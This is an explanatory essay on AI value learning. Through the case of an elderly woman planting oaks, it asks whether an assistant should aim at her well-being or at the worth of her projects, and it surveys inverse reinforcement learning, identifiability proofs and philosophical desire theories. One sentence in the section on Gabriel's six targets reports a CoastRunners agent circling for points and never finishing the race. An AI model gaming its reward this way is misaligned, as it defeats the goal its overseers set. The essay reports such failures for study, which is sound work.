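# Whether AI that learns values from people's choices should aim at their well-being or at the value they find in their projects

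## Value learning and the question of its target

Value learning is the attempt to infer from a person's behaviour, feedback or statements what they value, so that an AI system can act on it. Suppose an old woman has an AI assistant that helps with her garden and her accounts. The assistant watches her plant oaks in a field she owns. The work is slow and hurts her back, and it takes money and afternoons she could have spent on things she enjoys more. She knows the oaks will mature long after she is dead. The assistant has to decide what to infer from this about what she values.

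The assistant may have learned that planting makes her happy, or that a grown wood in that field matters to her whether or not she benefits from it. Most of the time, it orders more saplings either way. Which one it learned matters when the digging begins to make her miserable, or when she has died and someone offers to buy the field.

The *Value Learning* page on the forum LessWrong traces the proposal to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. The learner in that paper considers many possible accounts of what people might value and weighs each by how likely it is, instead of committing to one.

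The engineering comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A reward function sets the reward by giving each situation or action a score. Normally a programmer writes this function. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, the system instead observes someone's actions and looks for a reward function under which those actions would have been good. For the planter, it would look for a function that scores an autumn of planting above an autumn by the fire. Chatbot developers do something similar when they train on human feedback. People pick the better of two answers, the developers fit a reward function to those choices, and the model learns to produce answers that score well.

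Both methods draw on an older idea from economics, revealed preference, which is a ranking of options inferred from what someone chooses among those available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry explains that pleasure and pain are inside people's heads, hard to measure and harder to compare between people, whereas anyone can observe a choice. Economists therefore came to think of well-being as the satisfaction of preferences, and of choices as evidence of those preferences. This combines an inference from choices to preferences with another from preferences to well-being. If the planter understood her options and wasn't acting on a whim, it is fairly safe to conclude from her choices that she ranks oaks above comfort. Philosophers dispute whether it follows that the oaks are good for her.

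### Well-being and the worth of a project

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The term covers only what is good for someone, and something can be beautiful or morally admirable without being good for anyone. Most writers follow Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) in sorting theories of well-being into three families. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* reproduces Parfit's wording, then argues for a more expansive classification.

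- **Experience.** Only the quality of a person's experiences counts; for hedonists, the best-known members of this family, that means the balance of pleasure over pain. The oaks can add what the planter feels while she digs and pictures them, and no more.
- **Desire.** Well-being consists in getting what one wants, whether or not one learns of it. A grown wood might then count in her favour although she never sees it.
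- **Objective goods.** Certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whatever she happens to feel about them. What the oaks do for her depends on what belongs on the list. The psychologist Martin Seligman's version includes accomplishment, which would give them a way in.

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) start from the same three families to discuss how assistants should be designed. They advise developers not to rely on users' preferences or intentions alone, partly because what people prefer can differ from what is good for them.

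The planter may also not be thinking about her own good at all. A project is a lasting aim around which someone organises effort, such as a book, a cause, a family or a forest. Its personal value is the importance that it and its success have from that person's standpoint, whether or not they make the person better off. The Stanford entry on well-being describes someone who has a chance to achieve something significant, but only by enduring several years' discomfort. They may ask whether the project is worth pursuing from the point of view of their own well-being. The question is sensible, and the answer could be no. The person might go ahead anyway, and it would be strange to conclude that they had made a mistake about what mattered to them.

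The philosopher T. M. Scanlon counts success in one's rational aims among the things that make a life go well. If he is right, part of a project's worth is already part of well-being. Well-being and the value people find in their projects would still be different targets. An assistant that aimed at the planter's well-being would also consider her back, her sleep and her companionship, and might reasonably try to talk her out of the lower field.

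Here, "personal value" always means the importance of a project to the person who has it, whether or not the project does that person any good. Some philosophers instead use the phrase as another name for well-being. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* entry, when we call something "good for" a person, we usually mean that it contributes to that person's welfare. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2011), in *Personal Value*, complains that this link has become too automatic. He contrasts justice, which has value full stop, with your children, who have value for you.

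### Gabriel's six targets

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel 2020) is a standard starting point for the question of what an AI system should align with. Iason Gabriel, who works at DeepMind, noticed that researchers described their goal in phrases that sounded similar but meant different things. Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 of the purpose we "really desire", the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 referred to human values, and a 2018 research agenda referred to the user's intentions. Gabriel distinguished six possible targets, most of which fix a problem with the one before.

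A system that follows *instructions* does what the person tells it to do, which may not be what the person wants. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food did too. An AI system that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points went round in circles collecting them and never finished the race. A system that follows *expressed intentions* does what the person means, which requires a good understanding of language and culture. But people sometimes intend foolish or cruel things, and a fast system will meet many situations that nobody has formed an intention about.

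A system that follows *revealed preferences* does what a person's behaviour shows she prefers. Data on behaviour are easy to get, and economists have long experience with them. Gabriel objects that people choose things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction; that they have preferences about how other people should live, some of them malicious; and that people with few opportunities learn to want little. A technical difficulty is that many different reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Behaviour also offers little guidance for situations that rarely arise, such as emergencies.

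*Informed preferences* are what the person would want if she were rational and informed. This removes many errors, but the system then works from a corrected version of what it observed, and somebody has to choose the correction. Well-informed people can also still want to hurt themselves or others. *Interests*, or well-being, are what is objectively best for the person. Gabriel thinks people agree fairly well on the core of this, such as health, security, education and relationships, and a system that aimed at it would not assist in self-harm. It would still need a way to settle conflicts between people's interests, and it might overlook things that matter apart from anybody's interest, such as the natural environment. A system that aimed at *values* would do what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. Gabriel prefers a version of this in which people who disagree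 about morality agree on shared principles through a fair process.

None of the targets on Gabriel's list fits the planter well. The oaks can matter to her without being good for her, so *interests* may leave them out. *Values*, in Gabriel's moral sense, doesn't describe her very well either, because she has no duty to plant them. He says that target covers everything people care about, but his examples are the natural world, the welfare of animals and the claims of people not yet born, and none is a particular person's wood. The two kinds of preference do include the oaks, but only along with everything else she has ever chosen, such as her brand of tea.

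### How much Russell puts into "preferences"

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who helped to start inverse reinforcement learning, accepts that breadth. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he restates three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*: the machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences; it starts out uncertain what those preferences are; and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. The uncertainty makes the machine safer, because a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to defer to them and to let them switch it off. A machine with a fixed objective will pursue it even when the designer has got it wrong.

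Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, defines preferences as holding "among lotteries over complete futures". A lottery here is a gamble that assigns a probability to each of several outcomes, and the outcomes are whole courses the world might take. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he writes that preferences "cover everything you might care about, arbitrarily far into the future". So the planter's preferences include what stands in the field after her death.

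Russell also defines behaviour broadly. He includes inaction, requests, commands, permissions, and even artifacts and social structures, so a machine can learn from what people say as well as what they do. He recognises that choices can misrepresent what people want. A chess player who blunders did not want to lose, but a machine that assumed perfect rationality would conclude that the player did. He adds that people organise what they do under larger commitments, such as writing an essay, and choose smaller steps to serve them. A machine therefore needs to know about the commitments to interpret the steps, which is close to saying that it must know about people's projects.

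The definition leaves out the reason for a ranking. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, one reader's summary of the book, reports that Russell uses "preference" as an economist would, for whatever a person would rather choose from a set of options, and that he distinguishes this from making people happy. In this sense, she can prefer a future with the wood to one without it, and the ranking is the same whether or not she expects to benefit. Russell's machine doesn't need to distinguish the two cases, which is a real advantage as long as she is there to consult and her choices are sound. It becomes a difficulty when the assistant must decide whether one of her choices was a mistake, because a mistake about her own comfort and a mistake about how to grow a wood call for different corrections.

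### What researchers use in place of values

Researchers have not settled what value learning should aim at. The fullest evidence comes from *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, an August 2026 audit by Smart, Ahmed and colleagues. They started with four papers on training AI systems from human feedback, each cited more than a thousand times, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two team members read each remaining paper and answered thirteen questions about it.

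In 79% of the papers, the researchers neither defined nor described what they meant by values. In 82% they used preferences as a stand-in for values, and in 9% they used principles, meaning ideals or standards such as truth or human rights. In 91% they did not identify whose values the system was supposed to follow.

The 82% is probably too high for the field as a whole, because three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, and researchers who cite such work are more likely than most to work with preferences themselves. The readers agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, but only 75% of the time on whether it defined values at all. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance and has a maximum of 1, was a weak 0.22 for the second question. A larger limitation for the question of the target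 is that the readers could choose preferences, principles or "not applicable", but not well-being. The audit therefore shows that these researchers seldom explained what they were aiming at, but not how many of them supposed that satisfying preferences would make people better off.

Work from 2026 suggests that the confusion continued after the period the audit sampled. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that training on human feedback treats a deep moral commitment and a passing taste exactly alike. *Positive Alignment* (2026) objects to preference-based training on the ground that preferences and well-being often diverge. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, still uses Gabriel's distinctions to lay out the options, and argues that human values do not determine a single target.

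Three answers are worth testing for an assistant that serves one person. It could aim at the planter's well-being, on some theory of well-being, and treat her choices as evidence, sometimes poor, of what is good for her. It could aim at the value she finds in her projects, in which case the wood's success would still count after her death, even if it did nothing for her. Or it could take her preferences as they are, including those for both comfort and oaks, and help with whatever she ranks higher without asking why. Most of the researchers in the audit worked with preferences, usually without arguing for them, so a case for either of the other answers has to show that it is better than this one.

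## How a reward function is inferred from choices, and what choices leave open

Under any of the three answers, the assistant has to infer what the planter values from what she does. The most developed method, inverse reinforcement learning, uses a record of her actions and an assumption about how people choose to calculate how probable each candidate reward function is.

### From a record of actions to a posterior

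The record lists situations and actions. For example, on Tuesday the planter had a free, dry afternoon and planted, but on Wednesday she had another and sat by the fire. People choose with consequences in mind, so the assistant also needs information about what each action tends to lead to. Researchers usually represent this as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards expected to follow.

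Next comes a behavioural model, which is a rule for how someone with a given reward function would act. Ng and Russell assumed in 2000 that people always take the action with the highest value. An assistant that assumed this would have trouble with Wednesday. If planting was the better option she should not have rested, so it would have to conclude that she values the two exactly equally. Most researchers now allow for some randomness, commonly through the logit rule, also known as softmax or Boltzmann rationality:

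P(plant) = exp(β·Q(plant)) / [exp(β·Q(plant)) + exp(β·Q(rest))]

Q is the value of an action, and β sets how reliably she takes the better one. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always taking the better one. For a given β, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the two values. With β = 1, she plants with probability 0.73 if planting's value is higher by 1, 0.88 if it is higher by 2, and 0.95 if it is higher by 3.

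The assistant then compares candidate reward functions. In the Bayesian version, which Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007, it gives each candidate a prior probability, multiplies that by the probability of the recorded actions if that candidate were correct, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The resulting probability distribution over reward functions, called the posterior, shows how unsure the assistant should still be. Other methods return only the single function that fits best.

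The method works at scale. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a Google Maps project that fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The model's recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

### The same rule in economics and in chatbots

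In economics, Daniel McFadden used the logit rule in 1973 for one-off choices, and John Rust extended it in 1987 to sequences of choices whose effects build up over time. Rawat and Rust show that this work, called dynamic discrete choice, is mathematically almost the same as the main probabilistic form of inverse reinforcement learning, although the two fields developed separately.

Economists explain the randomness by assuming that the person always takes the best option, but for reasons that the observer only partly sees. Ramachandran and Amir treated it as error. The planter's Wednesday by the fire could therefore be a sensible response to a sore back that the record leaves out, or it could be a mistake. Both explanations give the same formula, and the data cannot settle which is right. But an assistant has a reason to nudge her back to the field only if it attributes her Wednesday by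 the fire to error.

Developers of language models use the two-option case, known as the Bradley–Terry model. If a reward model scores one answer r(A) and another r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]. Developers adjust the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Here too, only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a given question leaves the probabilities unchanged. Like a preference in Russell's sense, the score does not include the person's reason for choosing.

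### Two explanations of an afternoon's planting

Two hypotheses could explain how the planter spends her afternoons, with β set to 1 in both. On the enjoyment hypothesis, an afternoon of planting is worth 3 to her, an afternoon of rest is worth 2, and the future oaks are worth nothing. On the legacy hypothesis, rest is still worth 2 and the planting itself is worth only 1, but the oak she will never see adds 2 after discounting, which brings the total for planting to 3.

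| Hypothesis | Planting | Resting | Future oak | Probability she plants | Same, if the land is to be cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Legacy | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Planting has a reward 1 higher than resting under both hypotheses, so any record of ordinary afternoons is equally probable under both. The assistant's odds between them therefore never change. If it starts at even odds, then after ten thousand afternoons it will have a very precise estimate of the probability that the person plants, 0.73, but will still be at even odds about which hypothesis explains the planting.

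Then she learns that a developer will clear the land when she dies. Under enjoyment, the probability that she plants is still 0.73, because the digging is as pleasant as before. Under legacy, planting loses the 2 units of reward that came from the oak and is now worth 1 less than resting, so the probability falls to 0.27. If she plants anyway, the odds on enjoyment rise by a factor of 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. If she rests, the odds on legacy rise by the same factor. One afternoon is weak evidence, but over ten afternoons, seven plantings and three rests would multiply the odds on enjoyment by about 55.

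The test works only if she believes the news. If she expects the developer to go bankrupt first, the legacy hypothesis still predicts that she will plant, so an assistant that misjudged her expectations would misread her values.

A third hypothesis is that the digging is worth 1 to her, the pleasure of picturing a grown wood while she digs is worth 2, and the wood itself is worth nothing. News of the clearance would spoil that pleasure, so this hypothesis also predicts 0.27. But a hedonist would count all of this value as her well-being, because it all lies in her experience. The clearance therefore separates motives that depend on her expecting a wood from motives that don't, which is not quite the same as separating her well-being from her project. To do that, the assistant would need to see her choose between a wood that survives while she thinks it lost and one that is lost while she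 thinks it survives. Experimenters have given people choices of this kind. Even if she chose the surviving wood, a desire theorist could still say that its survival is good for her.

### Why many reward functions fit

Economists call this the problem of identification. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes it as whether the data can distinguish the true model from others that would look the same to an observer. Under the logit rule with β = 1, the log-odds that she plants equal Q(plant) − Q(rest). Choices therefore determine differences in value, and each value combines an action's immediate reward with everything it leads to later.

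Rawat and Rust give the general recipe for a rival explanation. Take any reward function r and any function h that assigns a number to each state. The new reward function

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·(expected h of the next state) − h(s)

where γ is the discount factor, produces the same behaviour as r. Whatever the formula adds on the way into a state, it takes off again on the way out. Give the state "sapling in the ground" an h that is worth 2 on the afternoon of planting. The reward for planting goes up from 1 to 3, the reward for the grown oak goes down from 2 to 0, and the legacy hypothesis has become the enjoyment hypothesis. In the extreme case the reward for each action is just the logarithm of how often she takes it, −0.31 for planting and −1.31 for resting. This fits her afternoons perfectly, and all it amounts to is that she gets more reward from whatever she does more often.

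Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved exactly which reward functions predict the same choices under the logit rule. They differ only by this shifting of reward between steps, or by changes to the rewards of particular outcomes that leave each action's expected reward the same. The second kind of change can give any reward to an outcome that never happens. Nobody clears the field during the ordinary afternoons, so the record doesn't constrain what a cleared field is worth to her.

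The ambiguity does no harm while the environment stays the same, because the tied functions all rank every possible course of action in the same order. An assistant can pick any of them and go on ordering saplings. But Skalse and Abate proved that if the probabilities linking actions to outcomes change at all, two reward functions that fitted the same behaviour in the old environment can rank courses of action in opposite orders in the new one. A different discount factor has the same effect. This is a particular problem for projects that outlast people, because an assistant that looks after the wood after the planter dies will face situations in which she never made a choice.

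### What a consistency test shows

The methods so far assume that some reward function lies behind the behaviour. For purchases at known prices, economists can check this with the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Suppose that in spring saplings cost £10 and concert tickets £20, and the planter spends £100 on two saplings and four tickets. She could have had four saplings and two tickets for £80, so she apparently ranks the first bundle higher. In autumn the prices are swapped, and she spends £100 on four saplings and two tickets, although the spring bundle would now cost only £80. She has ranked each bundle above the other, and no fixed ranking on which more is always better can explain both purchases. GARP rules out such circles of any length. If she has ranked one bundle at least as high as another through a chain of choices, she must not buy the second when the first is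 strictly cheaper.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) builds on a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat, who proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function explains all of them. (A utility function serves here as a reward function.) The theorem also gives a way to construct a whole family of such functions. They are ordinal, which means that only the order of the numbers they assign matters, so any transformation that preserves the order fits the purchases equally well. If the planter's purchases satisfy GARP, the assistant knows that they are consistent with one another, but not how much more she values one bundle than another, or whether she buys saplings for the pleasure of planting or for the wood.

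Krishnamurthy mainly uses the test to detect whether an adversary's radar is adapting its signals to achieve a goal. A radar can pass, though nobody supposes that a radar has well-being or that its signals matter to it, so passing the test does not establish either.

Failing the test is also hard to interpret. The planter might have been careless in autumn, or she might have grown fonder of trees over the summer. Someone who chooses by the logit rule will sometimes fail by chance. A consistent person can also fail if the observer measures her purchases inaccurately, and Krishnamurthy develops a statistical version of the test for that case.

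### Separating values from mistakes

In the land-clearing test, the assistant assumed that the planter tends to choose what she values more. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what happens without that assumption. They split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into actions and includes every bias and mistake. They then asked whether even an observer who knew what the person would do in every situation could recover the two parts.

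It can't, because for any reward function at all there is some planner that turns it into the observed behaviour. Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing, and proved that this does not help. Three absurd explanations are always about as simple as any explanation can be:

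- she values nothing, and just behaves as she does;
- she values doing whatever she does at each moment, and looks no further ahead;
- she hates whatever she does, and always picks what she hates most.

They also proved that every explanation has a mirror image of about the same complexity, with all the values reversed and a planner that aims at the worst. In the planter's case, reversed enjoyment would make planting worth −3 and resting −2, and she would lean toward the lower number. This explanation gives planting a probability of 0.73 both before and after the news about the land. Reversed legacy gives 0.73 before and 0.27 after. These are the same predictions that enjoyment and legacy make unreversed, so the land-clearing test can distinguish enjoyment from legacy but cannot distinguish either from its mirror image, and neither could any further change of environment.

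The proofs make the mild assumption that the programming language is "reasonable", meaning that a few basic operations such as reversing a sign take little code. They are enough to show that simplicity won't separate a person's values from her errors. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued, though only as a conjecture, that the explanation people would find sensible is more complex than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd ones.

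Nobody believes that the planter hates oaks and plants them by mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann explain that people judge one another using shared assumptions about what humans are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, because observation alone could not have supplied them. People easily agree on such assumptions in extreme cases but differ in ordinary ones. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and an experiment in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

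The choice between targets depends on less extreme cases. Suppose she cares only about her own comfort, and every morning she expects an afternoon's planting to feel like a 3, but it actually feels like a 1. This hypothesis predicts the same choices as the hypothesis that she enjoys planting, with or without the clearance. But if it is true, an assistant that aimed at her well-being should tell her that she would be happier by the fire. Her choices would not expose the error, though asking her each evening how the afternoon went might.

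### When the model of choice is slightly wrong

An assistant can reasonably rule out mirror images by assuming something like the logit rule, which is roughly true of people. Whether roughly true is good enough depends on what the assistant needs to know. Skalse and Abate proved that if it only needs to know which course of action is best, the logit rule works as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. If it needs the full ranking of courses of action, the only error the rule tolerates is a wrong value of β. The older assumption that people choose perfectly tolerates no error in either case.

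The full ranking matters whenever the best option is unavailable. If the planter can't have her wood in the lower field, the assistant has to know whether she would prefer a smaller wood elsewhere or no more digging.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how far off the inferred reward function could be. Their scale runs from 0, when two reward functions rank all courses of action alike, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. Unrelated functions score about 0.5. They proved that if the assistant is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about what actions lead to, it cannot guarantee an error below 0.5.

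These are worst-case results. A single contrived pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee, and Skalse and Abate note that a narrower set of candidates might avoid some of the trouble. But long projects can run into the problem without contrived examples. Suppose an oak takes sixty years to mature, and the prospect of the mature tree is worth 2 to the planter today. If each year's delay shrinks a reward by 1%, the oak must be worth about 3.7 when it matures; if by 3%, about 12.4. Published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, so an assistant could easily be wrong by that much, though the same error would make no difference for a cup of tea this afternoon.

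### What restores identifiability

The cleanest remedy is to observe the person in a second environment, as in the planter example. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that observing someone in two environments whose actions lead to sufficiently different outcomes determines the reward function up to a constant, provided the observer has the right model of choice. Rawat and Rust also report that the choices of people with different planning horizons together reveal both their rewards and their discount factors. An assistant cannot threaten to clear people's land, but it can learn from natural experiments in their lives, such as a diagnosis, a change in planning law, or the discovery that a child doesn't want the farm. It can also ask the planter what she would do if the field were going to be cleared. Asking takes almost no effort, but it works only if her answer matches what she would really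 do.

Economists more often assume that the observer already knows the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. The other rewards can then be inferred from behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people reading serial fiction in instalments, in which the anchor was quitting: a reader who stops gets zero from then on. That is plausible for serial fiction, but it would be a serious mistake for the planter, because the natural place to put the zero is at her death. If everything after that point is worth nothing, then planting must be worth 3 in itself, and the assistant has adopted the enjoyment hypothesis before looking at any evidence. The inferred rewards would still fit her ordinary afternoons perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the problem.

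Restricting the form of the reward function can also help. In a 2018 simulation by Fu and colleagues, a four-legged robot trained with one learning method failed completely when the researchers disabled two of its legs. Another method, which separated the reward from the workings of the environment, produced a reward function from which the disabled robot learned to crawl. The supporting theorem requires that actions have fully predictable results and that rewards depend only on the state someone is in, not on what they do there. Rawat and Rust point out that economic applications rarely meet these conditions. A woman who digs may not meet them either, because she may simply like digging.

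With suitable assumptions, the methods can predict behaviour in new conditions. Rawat and Rust cite a 2006 study in which Todd and Wolpin fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treated group would behave. Some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the observed choices, so the assistant doesn't always need to determine which one is right. But whether to sell the field after the planter's death depends on the reward function. The enjoyment function gives the standing wood a value of 0, the legacy function gives it 2, and the choices made on ordinary afternoons are consistent with both.

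## Whether satisfying a preference makes a person better off

Even if the assistant overcomes these difficulties and knows that the planter prefers a field of oaks to a comfortable winter, it still has to decide whether the oaks are good for her. Many economists think there is nothing left to decide, because they believe that being well off consists in getting what one prefers.

The view that satisfying a preference makes a person better off is the desire theory stated in terms of preferences. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) distinguishes three versions of it. The *actual* version counts the preferences people have when they choose. The *informed* version counts those they can form from accurate information and careful judgement. The *ideal* version counts those they would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought.

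Part of the view's appeal is respect for people's own judgement. Hausman (2022) explains in *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare* that economists who hold the view can let individuals determine what makes them better or worse off. The view also makes well-being measurable. If the planter would pay up to £400 for a fence to keep deer off her saplings, a cost-benefit analyst can record the fence as worth £400 to her without knowing why she wants it.

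Neither attraction shows that the view is true. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, points out that making well-being easier to measure does not make a theory more likely to be correct. Respect for people's judgement can count against the view. If the planter says she wants the wood even though it will do her no good, an economist who records a benefit to her is overruling her judgement.

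### Egoism by definition

Economists used to have more reason to think that satisfying a preference makes a person better off. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, a paper on what economists mean by consistency, explains that in classical models of utility, "preference" meant more than an ordering of choices. A hedonist, for example, could say that people prefer whatever gives them more pleasure, and so had a reason to think that what they prefer is good for them. An economist who only infers an ordering from people's choices needs a different reason to think so.

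In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", the economist Amartya Sen objected that his colleagues used a single preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done and describe what he actually chooses (passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). Sen wrote that a person "must be a bit of a fool" if he has no use for the distinctions between these.

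Sen argues that economists ascribe to a person whatever ordering fits her choices, provided the choices are consistent, and then define her interests as getting what ranks higher in that ordering. It follows that every consistent person pursues her own interests, whatever she does and for whatever reason. Sen called this "definitional egoism". If the planter's purchases pass the GARP test, she counts as self-interested whether she bought the saplings for her own pleasure, for the village children or because she had promised her father.

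An economist can escape by treating "welfare" as a technical name for a position in the ordering, and Fumagalli notes that some do. But then the claim that a policy increases welfare gives nobody a reason to think it good for people. Sen's argument is less damaging to a theorist who treats preferences as states of mind that exist apart from choices. To say that satisfying such a state benefits the person who has it is a substantial claim, which could be true or false. (Sen later separated a person's well-being from her "agency", her pursuit of whatever goals she values.)

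### The father and the stranger

Mark Overvold argued that the substantial claim is false as well. His example, which Heathwood retells with added detail in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (2011), is a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. He isn't rich, but he has a large life insurance policy. After careful thought, he takes his own life and makes it look like an accident. The sons go to college and live happily. Had he lived, he would sometimes have felt guilty about their education, but he would have had a long and satisfying life. It seems obvious that he sacrificed some of his own well-being for their sake.

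The argument runs as follows.

1. An act is a self-sacrifice only if the person does it voluntarily, knows what it will cost, and ends up worse off than she could have been.
2. Whatever a person does voluntarily is what she most wants to do.
3. If she is informed, what she most wants to do is what is best for her.
4. So an informed and voluntary act never leaves her worse off, and nobody can sacrifice herself.

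Premise 3 is the theory under attack. In premise 2, "want" covers any motive, including a sense of duty, as it does in Overvold's *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice* (1980). The things people often do out of duty, without wanting to in the ordinary sense, are therefore not counterexamples to the premise. The theory Overvold was attacking used the word in the same broad way, and a learner that infers rewards from choices also treats any motive as a want.

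On the legacy hypothesis from the previous section, planting beats resting by 1 only because the future oak adds 2. An assistant that treats reward as well-being would conclude that planting leaves her better off by 1. But if the oak matters to her without being good for her, planting leaves her worse off by 1, and the assistant would mistake a sacrifice for a gain each time she plants.

Derek Parfit's objection uses a case in which no one makes a choice. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines meeting a stranger who has an apparently fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit ever hearing of it. If getting what we want is always good for us, even when we never learn of it, then the recovery made Parfit's life go better. He found that implausible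 and rejected the theory.

In Parfit's case, a traveller wants a stranger to recover from an illness and never hears that the stranger did. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, changes the case so that the traveller keeps wanting the recovery for years and hears of it when it happens. The recovery itself still doesn't seem to make him better off, so the problem must be what the desire is about, not just that he never hears the news. Parfit's own alternative, the Success Theory, counts only people's desires about their own lives.

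The planter's wood is a harder case than the stranger's illness in Parfit's example, because she has spent years working on it and a fair description of her life would have to mention it. Parfit's example refutes the claim that satisfying a desire always benefits the person who has it, but it leaves open whether something beyond a person's experience can benefit her.

### Restricting the desires that count

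Overvold's remedy was to count fewer desires towards a person's self-interest. On his account, a desire counts only if it is logically impossible for what she wants to be the case at a time when she doesn't exist. The planter's wish to be out digging on Tuesday counts, because she can't dig without existing. Her wish for a grown wood in the field doesn't count, because a wood can stand there whether or not she exists. Nor does the father's wish for his sons' education or the traveller's wish for a stranger's recovery. This makes self-sacrifice possible again, because people can act on desires that don't count towards their own good.

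Overvold accepted that the events he excluded can still affect someone's well-being indirectly. If the sight of young oaks cheers the planter up, the oaks add to her well-being only by helping to satisfy her wish to be cheerful.

One proposal is that satisfying a preference makes someone better off only if the preference could not be satisfied without her existing. Heathwood objects that this excludes too much. If someone's dearest wish tonight is that her team should win, and it does, then the night went well for her in at least that respect, although the team could have won without her. The same is true of people's wishes for their children and their most cherished projects. Barrett, drawing on the philosopher David Velleman, objects that the test also includes too much. Nobody can do her duty without existing, so a wish to do one's duty passes, and the test implies that someone who ruins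 herself to satisfy that wish has done well for herself.

Richard Brandt, whose earlier theory Overvold had criticized, accepted the argument but found the restriction counterintuitive. In *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, he gives up the desire theory altogether, because people don't think an event worthwhile if they don't like it when it comes, and because the theory can't determine what is good for someone whose desires change. He proposes to measure how good an event is for a person by the gratification it brings her, provided that it would still gratify her if she were fully informed. This brings him close to the experience theories.

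Barrett tries to save the desire theory by asking for whose sake a person wants something. A father might want his daughter to win a prize for her sake or for his own. He wants the same thing in both cases, and may want it just as strongly, so Barrett concludes that "for whose sake" is a separate feature of a desire. On this view, only what a person wants for her own sake is good for her. The traveller wants the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so the recovery doesn't benefit the traveller. But parents often want their children to do well for the parents' sake as well as the children's, which explains why a child's success can be good for a parent.

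The planter's choices would not reveal for whose sake she wants the trees, since she would buy the same saplings for herself, for the village or for nobody in particular. An assistant could ask her, though people don't always know the answer.

### Adding up the desires in a life

Heathwood's reply to Overvold keeps every desire, including those about other people, but changes how the theory compares lives. On the theory Overvold criticizes, the best life for a person is the one she would prefer, when informed, among all the whole lives she might lead. Heathwood instead adds up the desires satisfied during each life, weighted by strength, and subtracts those that are frustrated. On his view, the best life is the one with the highest balance, even if she prefers another at the moment of choice.

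The father prefers the short life in which his sons go to college. But the long life would satisfy his other desires for decades, which can easily outweigh his recurring guilt. So he knowingly chooses the life that is worse for him, and the theory allows for his sacrifice. The planter's case could be similar. Suppose she wants the wood with strength 10, and knows that a winter's digging will ruin her back and frustrate two hundred small desires over the next decade, each of strength 0.1. She may still prefer to dig, even though the frustrated desires have a total strength of 20.

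Heathwood gives two counterexamples to the possible objection that anyone who saw these totals clearly would prefer the life with the higher one. First, people avoid the dentist even when they know they will regret it. Second, a good Samaritan might have to choose between two lives. In one, she would enjoy luxury while everyone else was miserable, and she wouldn't mind their misery. In the other, she would live a life of toil that she hated while everyone else flourished. She can see that the life of luxury would satisfy more of her desires and still choose the life of toil.

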